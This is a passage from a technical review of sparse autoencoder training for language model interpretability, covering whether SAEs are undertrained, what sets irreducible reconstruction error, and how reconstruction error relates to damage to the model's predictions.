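Basing the initial directions on real activations can give training a better start. Stevens describes a method, suggested by Anthropic, that starts each latent as a blend of a random vector and a randomly chosen activation, with the average activation subtracted. For SAEs, Anthropic suggests a weight of 0.8 on the activation. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the blend starts the latents closer to the directions in which the data vary most.

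Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, show how much this can matter. They measure how many directions a set of activations really uses by its effective rank. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values of the centred activations, which measure their spread along perpendicular directions, and let pᵢ be each value's share of the total. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

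The effective rank of four directions is 4 if they have equal spread, but about 2.6 if their shares of the total spread are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In language models from several families, attention layer outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their number of entries, compared with around 90% for the residual stream.

Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B, those trained on activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues think that random starting directions fit such activations badly. They therefore find the directions in which the activations vary most, project the random starting directions onto the space spanned by those directions, and copy the result to the encoder. Combined with SparseAdam, a version of Adam designed for gradients that are mostly zero, this reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1% in an SAE with a million latents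 trained on attention outputs. Reconstruction error and damage also fell as they projected onto fewer directions, up to a point.

An SAE in which 87% of the latents are dead is badly optimised, and training it for longer would be an inefficient way to fix it. The same problem might be why the 65,000-latent SAE described earlier, trained on an attention output of Qwen3-1.7B, explained so little variance. The remedy probably helps less on the residual stream, the source of most of the evidence about training length, because those activations already vary along most of the available directions.

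### Low-precision arithmetic

Computers usually store each number in 32 bits during training. Using 16 or 8 saves memory and time, but rounding can make a training curve go flat. Suppose an optimiser can store only whole numbers and tries to add 0.1 to a value of 10 at every step. Rounding to the nearest whole number leaves it at 10 forever. Stochastic rounding moves it to 11 with 10% probability, so the average increase is the intended 0.1.

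*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, tests how much precision SAE training needs. The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and k = 100, trained on Gemma 2 2B with 500 million tokens and eleven precision settings. The most sensitive measure was the error on tokens at the start of a text, which were excluded from training and have activations about 14 times as long as usual.

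| Setting | Error on these tokens, relative to full precision |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 0.99 |
| 8-bit matrix multiplications | 0.98 to 1.05 |
| 16-bit weights and optimiser state | 1.22 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state, stochastic rounding | 2.10 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit integer state | 23.5 |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit floating-point state | 65.7 |

Lower precision in the weights or multiplications did almost no harm, though the first three rows come from single runs. Storing the optimiser state (the two running averages that Adam keeps for every weight) as 8-bit integers lowered EV on ordinary tokens too, from 0.815 to 0.806. That is about 5% more error, and the drop in EV is about as large as the gain Koriagin and colleagues' widest SAE got from its last doubling of training. In a separate timing test with 262,144 latents, 16-bit weights and 8-bit state made each step 1.4 times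 as fast and used less than half the memory. The speed alone may not make up for the lost EV, so the main reason to use 8-bit state is to fit a wider SAE into memory.

The precision of the optimiser state can also change L0. With the same sparsity penalty, JumpReLU SAEs ended with an L0 of 17 with full-precision state and 70 with 8-bit state, because rounding erased most of the updates to the thresholds. In a shorter test with one seed, keeping only the thresholds' optimiser state at full precision largely fixed this.

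In these tests, two Goodfire runs with identical settings differed by only 0.0001 in EV. Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration in their grid only once, but if the noise is similar on Llama, gaps of 0.001 in the grid are probably real.

More training also raised the error on the excluded tokens. In SAEs with 8-bit state and 32,768 latents, it rose from 8 times the ordinary error after 114 million training tokens to 147 times after 909 million. A splice test that includes the start of each text could therefore show more damage even as the error on ordinary tokens falls.

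### Why the lowest squared error need not do the least damage

All the changes so far help an SAE minimise squared error, which treats every direction in the activation equally. The language model doesn't. For a small reconstruction error e, the KL divergence between the original and spliced predictions is approximately

KL ≈ ½ eᵀ F e

where F is a matrix that describes how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each direction. Suppose an SAE has one active latent left and can use it to capture either of two parts of an activation. Part A has a squared length of 1.0, and the predictions respond to it with a strength of 0.1. Part B has a squared length of 0.5 and a strength of 1.

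| Choice | Squared error left | Damage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Capture A, lose B | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Capture B, lose A | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Training on squared error leads to the first option, which halves the error but does five times the damage. No amount of extra training on the same objective will change that outcome.

End-to-end training avoids this by training the SAE on the spliced model's KL divergence, but it takes much more compute. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) estimates that each step typically takes about four times as much. The experimenter also has to run the whole language model instead of stopping at the SAE's layer, and can't share stored activations between SAEs. For six SAEs at a middle layer, these factors together can multiply the compute for collecting activations by as much as 48.

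### A short fine-tune on the model's predictions

Karvonen asked whether a brief period of end-to-end training would be enough. He trained TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B for 475 million tokens on squared error, then for 25 million on a combined loss:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

α changes with every batch so that both terms contribute equally. It has to be treated as a constant when computing gradients, or the KL term would cancel out. Without this balancing, the ratio between the two terms varied from 50 to 1,000 depending on the model, layer and preprocessing.

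Across his experiments, the fine-tune reduced the damage by 20% to 50%. At k = 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tuned SAE matched or beat one trained end to end for all 500 million tokens, and took about half the time to train. At k = 20, it did worse than full end-to-end training and had not converged.

The extra tokens can't explain much of this. Under Koriagin and colleagues' law, going from 475 to 500 million new activations raises EV by only about 0.0006. The learning rate was constant in these comparisons, so decay doesn't explain it either. The SAEs were trained on text in its original order, which may have handicapped the squared-error phase, since shuffled activations usually work better. But Karvonen also fine-tuned finished SAEBench SAEs that had been trained on shuffled activations, and their damage fell substantially too.

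A small correction can provide much of the benefit of fine-tuning. For an SAE with k = 80, Karvonen froze the weights and trained only a rank-2 correction, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a 2,304 by 65,536 matrix, the correction has less than a thousandth as many parameters as the matrix, yet it gave more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. Small adapters placed after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit, but adding them to a fine-tuned SAE helped very little. Karvonen concludes that these methods correct a common source of error. A correction this small can't add thousands of missing concepts to the SAE, so the error it repairs probably comes from a simpler mismatch between the reconstruction and what later layers respond to.

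These SAEs could have done 20% to 50% less damage at the same width and k, so in a broad sense they were badly trained. The improvement came from changing the objective, so it doesn't show that they were stopped early or that their reconstruction error could have fallen by a similar amount. When Karvonen fine-tuned on the KL divergence alone, the damage was almost the same as with the combined loss, but the squared error was much worse.

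### Adapting the language model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) insert a frozen SAE into a language model and train only low-rank corrections to the model's weight matrices, to bring its predictions closer to those of the original model. On Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, they adapted only the layers after the SAE, which left its latents and L0 unchanged. After 15 million tokens, the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE had shrunk by 30% to 55% across the widths, sparsities, layers and model sizes they tested. The corrections were still improving when training stopped. Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of adapting all the later layers.

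Chen and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on 2 billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 18,432 latents and an L0 of 64. They recorded the spliced model's loss against training time for a plain TopK SAE and an end-to-end SAE. After each tenth of the plain run, they also adapted the language model to the SAE at that stage of training. The table gives the time each approach took to reach a given loss.

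| Loss (nats) | Plain TopK | End-to-end SAE | TopK with adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.60 | 59 hours | 37 hours | 12 hours |
| 2.59 | not reached | 79 hours | 12 hours |
| 2.58 | not reached | 148 hours | 12 hours |
| 2.57 | not reached | 243 hours | 12 hours |

The plain TopK column is the most direct evidence here on longer training. The adapted results run to 107 hours, which suggests that the plain run took about 105. If so, its loss reached 2.60 a little over halfway through, and roughly 900 million further tokens lowered it by less than 0.01 nats. The timings don't include the original model's loss, so it is hard to say what share of the damage that reduction removed. If adapting the model removed 30% to 55% of the damage here too, the second half of training removed at most about an eighth of it, and possibly much less.

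End-to-end training brought the loss down to 2.57 with the same number of latents, the same L0 and an unchanged language model (end-to-end column), so this plateau was not the limit for an SAE of that size. Chen and colleagues think these SAEs may not have converged even after more than a week of training. They also took their learning rates from Gao and colleagues' recommendations without further tuning, so a better rate might improve either curve. On Llama 3.2 1B, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67 nats, lower than the adapted model's 2.70, while the plain SAE never reached 2.73.

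Results from adapting the model are weaker evidence about undertraining. When only later layers change, the SAE's reconstruction and error stay exactly the same, and those layers adjust to the error. Adapting the model this way might also reduce the damage from a perfectly trained SAE that lacked some information. Karvonen's experiments make a fault in the SAE more plausible, because changing only the SAE slightly outperformed adapting the model, and combining his fine-tune with other corrections added little.

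Adapting the model also makes SAE training length matter less. The SAE that reached 2.57 nats after 12 hours had trained on about 200 million tokens. Ten times as much SAE training lowered the adapted model's loss by about 0.02 nats, to 2.55.

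## Whether some reconstruction error cannot be trained away

Better recipes have lowered error and damage without changing width or L0, so a flat training curve is weak evidence of a limit. Comparisons of many SAEs make a stronger case. Curves fitted to SAE error match the data better if they level off above zero, and part of the error barely shrinks as SAEs get wider. Activations also seem to contain noise and curved shapes, which a sparse sum of fixed directions would reconstruct badly. If all this is right, some error would remain no matter how long an SAE was trained.

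Each of these claims has some support. Together they make a good case that some error falls very slowly as SAEs get wider, and a much weaker one that some error can't fall at all. Estimates of how much error can't be removed also depend on how well the widest SAEs were trained.

### The floor in the joint law

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to converged TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 adds two terms. The first shrinks as the width n grows. The second doesn't contain n, so it is the floor for a given k. For k = 32 and 16 million latents (taken here as 2^24), the terms are

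reducible part = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) = 0.100

floor = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k) = 0.199

The law therefore predicts a normalised error of about 0.30, and two thirds of that would remain however wide the SAE became. At k = 32, the other third shrinks as n^(−0.163), so halving it takes about 71 times as many latents. These figures extrapolate the law to a converged SAE of that size, but OpenAI's actual SAE had not converged.

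The table repeats the calculation for other values of k at the same width.

| Active latents (k) | Reducible part | Floor | Total | Floor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.347 | 61% |
| 32 | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 | 67% |
| 64 | 0.074 | 0.188 | 0.261 | 72% |
| 128 | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 | 77% |

Doubling k, the number of active latents, lowers the error floor by only about 6% but the reducible error by about a quarter. More active latents therefore help mostly by making the extra width more useful.

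Gao and colleagues had not been sure that there should be a floor, but they report that adding one substantially improved their fits for both converged and compute-optimal SAEs. However, the two fits give different floors. The constant in the compute-optimal curve is 0.09, less than half of 0.199, and the joint law would give a floor that low only with k around 360,000, far beyond the small values for which it holds. The fits use different runs, but both constants are supposed to be the error left on GPT-4's activations when resources are unlimited. At least one must be far off, so neither should be read as a precise measurement.

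The floor may also differ between language models. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed k, larger language models needed wider SAEs to reach the same error, and that the error fell more slowly as width increased. The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama-3.1 8B has an EV ceiling of 0.760 at k = 32, which corresponds to an error floor of 0.24.

### What a floor over width can mean

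An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct any activation perfectly, even with k = 1, so the lowest achievable error, E*(n, k), tends to zero as n grows. This is true even if the activations are pure noise. A fitted floor above zero therefore describes a curve that has become nearly flat over the widths someone has trained, rather than a limit that holds at unlimited width.

Such a curve still matters for training. E* never rises with width, so a narrow SAE can't do better than the best possible SAE a thousand times as wide. If the best possible error at that larger width is 0.2, no amount of training will get the narrow SAE below 0.2. But an experiment measures only the error the wide SAE reached, which may be higher than the lowest it could reach. If the wide SAE was badly trained, a measured error of 0.2 doesn't rule out a lower error for the narrow one.

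### Noise that looks like a floor

Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may be a mix of more and less structured components, and that reconstruction of the less structured ones improves more slowly with SAE width. In the extreme case, part of each activation would be random noise. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Gao and colleagues tested this with random vectors of 768 entries. SAE error on these vectors fell with width n as n^(−0.04), compared with about n^(−0.26) on real GPT-2 Small activations of the same size.

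Noise is hard to reconstruct because it is equally likely to point in any direction. With 131,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a random vector captures only about 2.6% of its squared length. With ten times as many, the closest captures about 3.2%.

Error that shrinks with an exponent of −0.04 is still falling, but it can easily be mistaken for a floor. Suppose an SAE starts with an error of 0.30 from structured components and 0.20 from noise, and each part shrinks at the rate Gao and colleagues measured.

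| Width | Structured part | Noise part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting width | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 10 times | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.347 |
| 100 times | 0.091 | 0.166 | 0.257 |
| 1,000 times | 0.050 | 0.152 | 0.202 |

A curve with a floor of 0.126 passes exactly through the first three totals and predicts 0.204 for the fourth, an error of 1%. The true floor here is zero, but nobody could tell that from data like these. The difference hardly matters in practice, because halving the noise part would take more than 30 million times the width.

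Zaher and colleagues compared a curve with a floor to three other shapes, including a sum of two power laws like the one in the table, on SAEs from six layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The curve with a floor scored best on the Akaike criterion at five of the six layers. Since that criterion penalises extra parameters and no layer had SAEs of more than seven widths, this curve may have scored best because it was simpler.

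Noise would account for a slow decline, but the test shows only how noise would behave if present, not how much of a real activation is noise. A component could also have structure that a sparse sum of directions doesn't capture.

### Curved sets of activations

Some concepts don't fit the standard picture of an SAE, in which each concept has one direction and a strength that varies from token to token. The days of the week, for example, could lie around a circle, where the position on the circle matters as well as the strength. Researchers call such a curved set a feature manifold. An SAE can only approximate it by placing several latents around it, each covering a short stretch. Zaher and colleagues cite a growing literature on such shapes in language models, including a 2025 paper by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath on how feature manifolds affect SAE scaling.

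How well this tiling works depends on the manifold's intrinsic dimension and its curvature. The intrinsic dimension d is the number of independent ways to move along the manifold, which is one for a circle and two for the surface of a sphere. Curvature is how quickly the manifold bends away from a flat patch touching it. Near the point where they touch, the gap between patch and manifold grows with the square of the distance from that point. Halving the size of every patch therefore cuts the gap to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth.

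However, halving the size of the patches on a d-dimensional manifold takes about 2^d times as many patches. That is twice as many for a circle and 65,536 times as many for a 16-dimensional manifold. A curved manifold with many dimensions can therefore leave an error that no dictionary of realistic size would remove.

Using more active latents can avoid this. A sparse code needs up to d directions for the flat patch and up to d(d+1)/2 more for the ways the manifold can bend away from it. The maximum total is 27 for d = 6, so 32 active latents are enough, but it rises to 35 for d = 7 and 135 for d = 15. Zaher and colleagues estimate intrinsic dimensions of about 15 to 26 at the Gemma layers where they could fit a floor, so an L0 of 50 falls well short.

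In an appendix they argue that when k is too small in this sense, curvature leaves an error that does not vanish even with infinitely many latents. That can't be right for the best possible SAE, because with enough latents the patches become arbitrarily small. In their conclusion they say more carefully that extra width reduces the error only slowly over the widths people can train, and they leave open what happens with infinitely many latents.

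### An experiment with artificial manifolds

In language models, intrinsic dimension and curvature tend to rise and fall together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two varied independently. Each manifold started as a flat patch with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. The researchers left 13 patches flat as controls and bent the rest with a sum of 256 random cosine waves, whose amplitude sets the curvature.

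For each manifold, they trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 and widths from 256 to 4,096, drawing fresh points at every step. They checked the error every 500 steps and counted an SAE as converged once its error had improved by less than 1% over four consecutive checks or fallen below 0.001. No SAE trained for more than 20,000 steps. The analysis covers the 113 curved manifolds with at least seven dimensions, where 32 active latents are too few to fit all of the curvature. The table shows what share of the variation between manifolds each property explains.

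| Outcome | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error at 4,096 latents | 23% | 51% | 76% |

Intrinsic dimension mainly determines how much extra width reduces the error, and curvature mainly determines how much error remains at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed the flat controls with errors below 0.00002, so the optimiser can find a near-perfect solution when an easy one exists. This makes bad training a less likely explanation for the errors on curved manifolds.

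This is the clearest evidence that the shape of the data alone can leave an SAE with a large error. It's less clear how much this applies to language models, because each artificial data set is one smooth manifold, whereas a real activation is thought to combine dozens of concepts out of many thousands. The percentages also depend on the ranges that the experimenters chose for the two properties. And training could stop while the error was still falling slowly, so longer training might have removed some of the error on the curved manifolds.

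### Error across the layers of Gemma 2

Zaher and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real activations, using 844 JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope suite. These cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B. Earlier laws, including Gao and colleagues' joint law, came from single layers, so this test is much broader.

They estimated intrinsic dimension by comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For curvature, they found the flat patch that best fits an activation's 30 nearest neighbours, did the same for its 200 nearest, and measured how much more of the variance the larger patch left unexplained. They used different text for these estimates than for measuring reconstruction error.

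Most layers had SAEs of only two widths, which is enough to measure how fast error falls between them but not to fit an error floor. At an L0 of 50, the curvature estimate alone accounted for 98% of the variation in this rate between the layers of the 2B model, and 93% in the 9B model. Extra width reduced error less in more curved layers.

Curvature and dimension change with depth, but so do many other things, so a correlation across layers could be a coincidence. To check this, Zaher and colleagues hid a block of neighbouring layers, fitted a model to the remaining layers (leaving out those right next to the block), and predicted the hidden ones. The two geometric estimates together explained 83% of the variation in SAE behaviour in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. The best prediction from depth alone explained 18% in the 9B model, and in the 2B model every prediction from depth did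 worse than guessing the average.

There is much less evidence about floors. Only six layers, three in each model, had SAEs at enough different widths to fit a floor. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and higher dimension had higher floors. Three layers would fall in a given order by chance one time in six, and this would happen in both models one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this result suggestive, which seems fair.

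### Were the wide SAEs trained long enough?

The most serious objection to any floor fitted over width is that wide SAEs need more training. If they get too little, their error is higher than it should be, which flattens the curve at the wide end and produces a floor in the fit. Even slight undertraining has a large effect. In this made-up example, the best possible error falls by 20% with every eightfold increase in width and has no floor.

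| Width | Best possible error | Training gap | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting width | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 8 times | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.244 |
| 64 times | 0.192 | 0.012 | 0.204 |

A curve fitted to the measured errors levels off at 0.104, about half of the widest SAE's error, but better training could have removed only 6% of the widest SAE's error. A 6% shortfall is quite plausible, since the estimates for the widest SAE in Koriagin and colleagues' grid ranged from 3% to 10%.

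In the Gemma Scope suite, training budgets grew fourfold from the narrowest SAEs to the widest. Zaher and colleagues point out that this is slower than under Gao and colleagues' n^0.65 rule. If 4 billion tokens were just enough for the narrowest SAEs, the widest needed about 60 billion but got roughly a quarter of that. However, the narrowest may have had far more than they needed. The last column of the table extends the earlier estimate from Koriagin and colleagues' grid, which assumes 640 million tokens are enough at 16,000 latents.

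| Latents | Tokens used | Needed if 16,000 latents need 4B | Needed if 16,000 latents need 0.64B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 4B | 4B | 0.6B |
| 131,000 | 8B | 15B | 2.5B |
| 524,000 | 8B | 38B | 6.1B |
| 1 million | 16B | 60B | 9.6B |

Under the first assumption, the SAEs with 524,000 latents have the largest shortfall, having been trained on about a fifth of the tokens they needed. Under the second, every SAE in the suite was trained on enough tokens. Koriagin and colleagues used a different language model and activation rule, so neither column is conclusive.

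At least some of the wide Gemma SAEs were badly trained. Before fitting floors, Zaher and colleagues removed 19 of 212 combinations of width and L0 that didn't fit a smooth, falling curve, including those where a wider SAE had a higher error than a narrower one. Most of the 19 were at 524,000 and a million latents. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the SAE with 131,000 latents did worse at an L0 of 50 than the one with 16,000. The filter removes such obvious failures but keeps any wide SAE that improved on its narrower neighbours by less than it should have.

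Undertraining would also make the reducible part of the error seem to fall faster than it does. In the made-up example, the fitted exponent is 0.16 and the true one is 0.11. At the three layers of Gemma 2 2B with fitted floors, Zaher and colleagues' exponents at an L0 of 50 are between 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 0.18 in Gao and colleagues' law for converged SAEs. The models, layers and activation rules all differ, so this is only a hint that the wide SAEs were undertrained.

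Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that their fits describe the released SAEs and not SAEs trained to convergence, and they have no runs on Gemma that control for this. They argue that the comparison between layers doesn't depend on the training schedule, since it was the same for every layer. That holds only if every layer needs about the same amount of training. If SAEs converge more slowly on highly curved activations, the wide SAEs at those layers would be the furthest from convergence, and undertraining could produce the same link between curvature and the floor. Training a few of the wide SAEs for longer, at one strongly curved layer and one flatter one, would show whether this happens.

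This objection applies less to Gao and colleagues' joint law, because they fitted it to SAEs trained to convergence. It still applies to some extent, since a wide SAE that improves slowly over a long time can meet their convergence tolerance when more training would still improve it.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Instead of fitting curves to the size of the error, one can ask what the error consists of. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split it into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation and a part that it can't. If x is the activation and x̂ the reconstruction, they look for the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to x − x̂. Then

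linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

The split can separate missing concepts from other failures. If the SAE has no latent for a concept, its error contains that concept's direction whenever the concept appears. A linear map can predict this error from the activation's component along that direction. TopK causes a different kind of error when it keeps a latent on one token but discards it on another, where enough other latents have larger values. A linear map predicts this error badly because it depends on which other concepts are present.

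Engels and colleagues used published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from 300 texts, fitted the map on 150,000 of them and tested it on the rest. The map explained 15% to 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A simpler linear probe predicted the size of the error on each token, explaining 70% to 95% of the variation. Wide SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as narrow ones.

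At the middle layers of both Gemma models, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given L0. Engels and colleagues conclude that the additional concepts wider SAEs learn must come from the linear part, and that SAEs may never learn the nonlinear part by getting wider. When they extrapolated the trends to very large widths, some linear error also remained.

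They tested whether the two parts really differ by training a new SAE on each for about 100 million tokens. The errors came from a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,000 latents, and the two parts were about equally large. The new SAEs explained 41% of the variance in the nonlinear part, which is supposedly unlearnable, and 46% in the linear part. Latents trained on the linear part also scored about five percentage points higher on interpretability. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small if the linear part contains missing concepts and the nonlinear part mostly doesn't.

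The nonlinear error also varied. It fell as L0 rose, as one would expect if much of it arises because too few latents can be active at once. At other layers it fell somewhat as width grew, though Engels and colleagues had fewer SAEs to compare there. Since the Gemma SAEs came from the Gemma Scope suite, the objection about training applies here too. A component that stays constant as SAEs get wider may not depend on width, or it may be one that better training would have reduced in the wide SAEs.

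The nonlinear part affects the language model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

### The encoder may choose the wrong latents

An SAE can have good directions and still reconstruct badly because its encoder picks the wrong ones. Finding the best k directions for an activation is a hard search problem, since directions overlap and the value of one depends on which others are used. The encoder skips this search and computes each latent's pre-activation separately. The resulting extra error, compared with the best code for the same decoder, is called the amortisation gap.

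Suppose latents A and B are at right angles, latent C has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with both, and the activation is A + B. If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the pre-activations are 1 for A, 1 for B and 1.2 for C. With k = 2, TopK keeps C and only one of the other two. Even with the best possible values, that pair misses 22% of the activation's squared length, while A and B would reconstruct it exactly. Training can reduce such mistakes by making the encoder's directions slightly different from the decoder's, but an encoder that computes only one dot product per latent can't avoid all of them.

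To test part of this gap, Gao and colleagues froze the decoder, kept the latents the encoder had chosen for each token, and adjusted only their values to minimise the squared error. This noticeably lowered the reconstruction error and the damage to the language model for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The adjustments were smaller for TopK, which doesn't suffer from shrinkage. However, the method can't replace a badly chosen latent, so it wouldn't recover any of the missing 22% in the example.

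Engels and colleagues let the choice of latents change too. They used gradient pursuit, which repeatedly adds the latent that best matches the remaining error and then updates the latents' values. With the same decoder and number of active latents per token, it lowered the total unexplained variance of Gemma 2 9B SAEs at layer 20 by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They suspect that the method mostly corrected easy linear errors such as shrinkage.

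The encoder is therefore probably not the source of most of the remaining error, at least with the decoders these SAEs had learned, but it could still account for more than 3–5%. Gradient pursuit is greedy, so it can also miss the best code, and in the example above it would start with C. More importantly, the decoder was trained alongside a weak encoder, so it may have learned directions that such an encoder can use. An SAE trained with a better search from the start might learn a different dictionary.

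Error from noise or curvature reflects properties of the activations, but the encoder's share of the error does not. Training the same SAE for longer would not remove whatever part of the encoder's share comes from using a single layer, but a different encoder could remove it at the same width and L0.

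## Whether lower reconstruction error means less damage and better features

Most of the experiments on training length measure reconstruction error, but people usually train an SAE to get a reconstruction that leaves the language model working normally and latents that correspond to something in the model. If more training lowers the error without improving either of these, undertraining hardly matters for their purposes. Either one may also keep improving after the error has stopped falling.

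### How error and damage move together

Gao and colleagues tested the link between error and damage by keeping L0 fixed and varying the width of their SAEs. Damage followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error, whether they measured it by KL divergence or by the rise in cross-entropy:

damage = a × error^b

Under such a law, cutting the error by a given percentage cuts the damage by a fixed percentage, whatever the starting error. With b = 1, an SAE with 10% less error does 10% less damage, and with b = 2 it does 19% less.

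The law's constants depend on the kind of SAE. On GPT-2 Small at an L0 of 128, TopK SAEs did less damage than SAEs with the same error but other activation functions. The law also failed to hold when Gao and colleagues raised k well above its training value, because the damage grew less than the error.

At some sites, even the ranking fails. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares several SAEs on Pythia, a family of small open language models. At layers 1 and 3 of the 70-million-parameter model, SAEs with a lower error always recovered more of the loss. At layer 5, the last one, an SAE with an error of 0.375 scored −35% and another with an error of 0.433 scored −16%. (A negative score means that the reconstruction did more damage than a vector of zeros.)

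### From widths to training lengths

The power law comes from SAEs of different widths, so it does not establish how damage changes with training length. A wider SAE gains new latents, often for rarer concepts. Longer training at a fixed width mostly improves the existing latents and may revive dead ones. Widening an SAE and training it longer can therefore remove different parts of the error, and some parts do more damage than others.

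Suppose the error has two parts of equal squared length, and the model's predictions are ten times as sensitive to the first part as to the second. Extra width removes 20% of the second part, while extra training removes 20% of the first. Both lower the total error by 10%, but the extra width reduces the damage by about 2% and the extra training by about 18%. We can't determine from a curve fitted across widths which part of the error longer training would mainly reduce in practice.

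*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log, reports a few direct measurements at fixed width and k. It uses TopK SAEs trained on middle layers of two Pythia models. Each SAE has 32 latents per activation dimension. The table gives the rise in the model's loss as a share of its original loss, and the share of latents active at least once in about 51,000 tokens of test text.

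| Model | k | Training tokens | Rise in loss | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 10M | 66% | 13% |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 50M | 33% | 44% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 10M | 27% | 62% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 100M | 10% | 95% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 10M | 29% | 50% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 100M | 8% | 94% |

In the first pair of runs, the unexplained variance fell by 29%, from 0.193 to 0.137, while the damage halved. This gives a b of about 2, so explained variance understated how much the extra training helped the model. The estimate is rough because each row comes from a single training seed, and the 95% interval for the damage in the shorter run, 53% to 83%, by itself allows any b from 1.4 to 2.7. The log has no sweep over width, so we can't tell from it whether a law fitted across widths would have predicted the wrong damage.

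These runs are also much shorter than those in Koriagin and colleagues' grid, which started at 128 million activations. An SAE with 87% of its latents silent can still improve easily, and damage may respond differently once the error has nearly stopped falling. In the last four rows, the larger model seemed slightly harder to reconstruct without damage after 10 million tokens but was easier after 100 million, so comparing models after short training can be misleading.

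The log also has a case in which higher explained variance (EV) came with more damage. At k = 8 and 10 million tokens, EV was 0.807 on the small model and 0.961 on the large one, yet the loss rose by 66% on the small model and 77% on the large one. The intervals for the damage overlap, but the large model had more damage at all six values of k. The reason seems to be that activations at the large model's middle layer vary almost entirely along one direction. From the log's figures, that direction holds between 85% and 92% of the variance, so an SAE that captured only that direction would already have an EV of at least 0.85. The large model's squared error was 3.7 times the small model's, but its EV was higher because its variance was 18 times as large.

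### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

A power law describes how damage changes as the error shrinks, but not whether the damage is large for an error of that size. In 2024 Gurnee compared SAE errors with random ones. For each activation x, he picked a random point at the same distance from x as its reconstruction x̂. He spliced each point into GPT-2 Small and compared the results. Since the two errors have the same length, any difference in KL divergence must come from their direction.

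On the residual stream, the SAE errors raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random errors did, depending on the layer. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Engels and colleagues cite the result as evidence that SAE errors are "pathological", as Gurnee called them.

Two further controls rule out simple explanations. Reconstructions tend to be too short because of shrinkage, so Gurnee tried activations with the original direction and the reconstruction's length. The KL divergence was almost zero. He also spliced in the reconstruction at a single token instead of across the whole text, in case errors on successive tokens reinforced each other. Except at one layer, for the token right after the spliced one, SAE errors still did more than twice as much damage as random ones. The ratio varied a lot between tokens, with many reconstructions about as harmful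 as a random error and others far worse.

For a sweep over training compute, this means that damage depends on two quantities that can move separately. For small errors, the damage is approximately

KL ≈ ½ × r × s × ‖e‖²

where s is the model's average sensitivity over all directions, ‖e‖² is the squared error and r is Gurnee's ratio. Suppose extra training lowers the squared error by 10%. If r stays at 3, the damage also falls by 10%. If r rises to 3.33 because training removed mostly harmless error, the damage doesn't change at all. And if r falls to 2.5, the damage falls by 25%. A sweep that records only reconstruction error would show the same 10% improvement in all three cases.

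A high r is compatible with Gao and colleagues' power law. If r were 3 at every width, damage would be proportional to error, with b equal to 1 and the constant a equal to three times its value for random errors.

Gurnee listed undertraining among the possible causes and suggested checking whether the gap changes with more training. He also suspected the random-error control. If a model's activations have 1,000 entries but occupy only 500 dimensions, and the model ignores the other 500, then on average half of a random error's squared length falls in the ignored dimensions. The random error therefore does half the damage of an equally long error confined to the dimensions that matter. For this to explain a ratio of 4.5, the model would have to ignore 78% of the dimensions.

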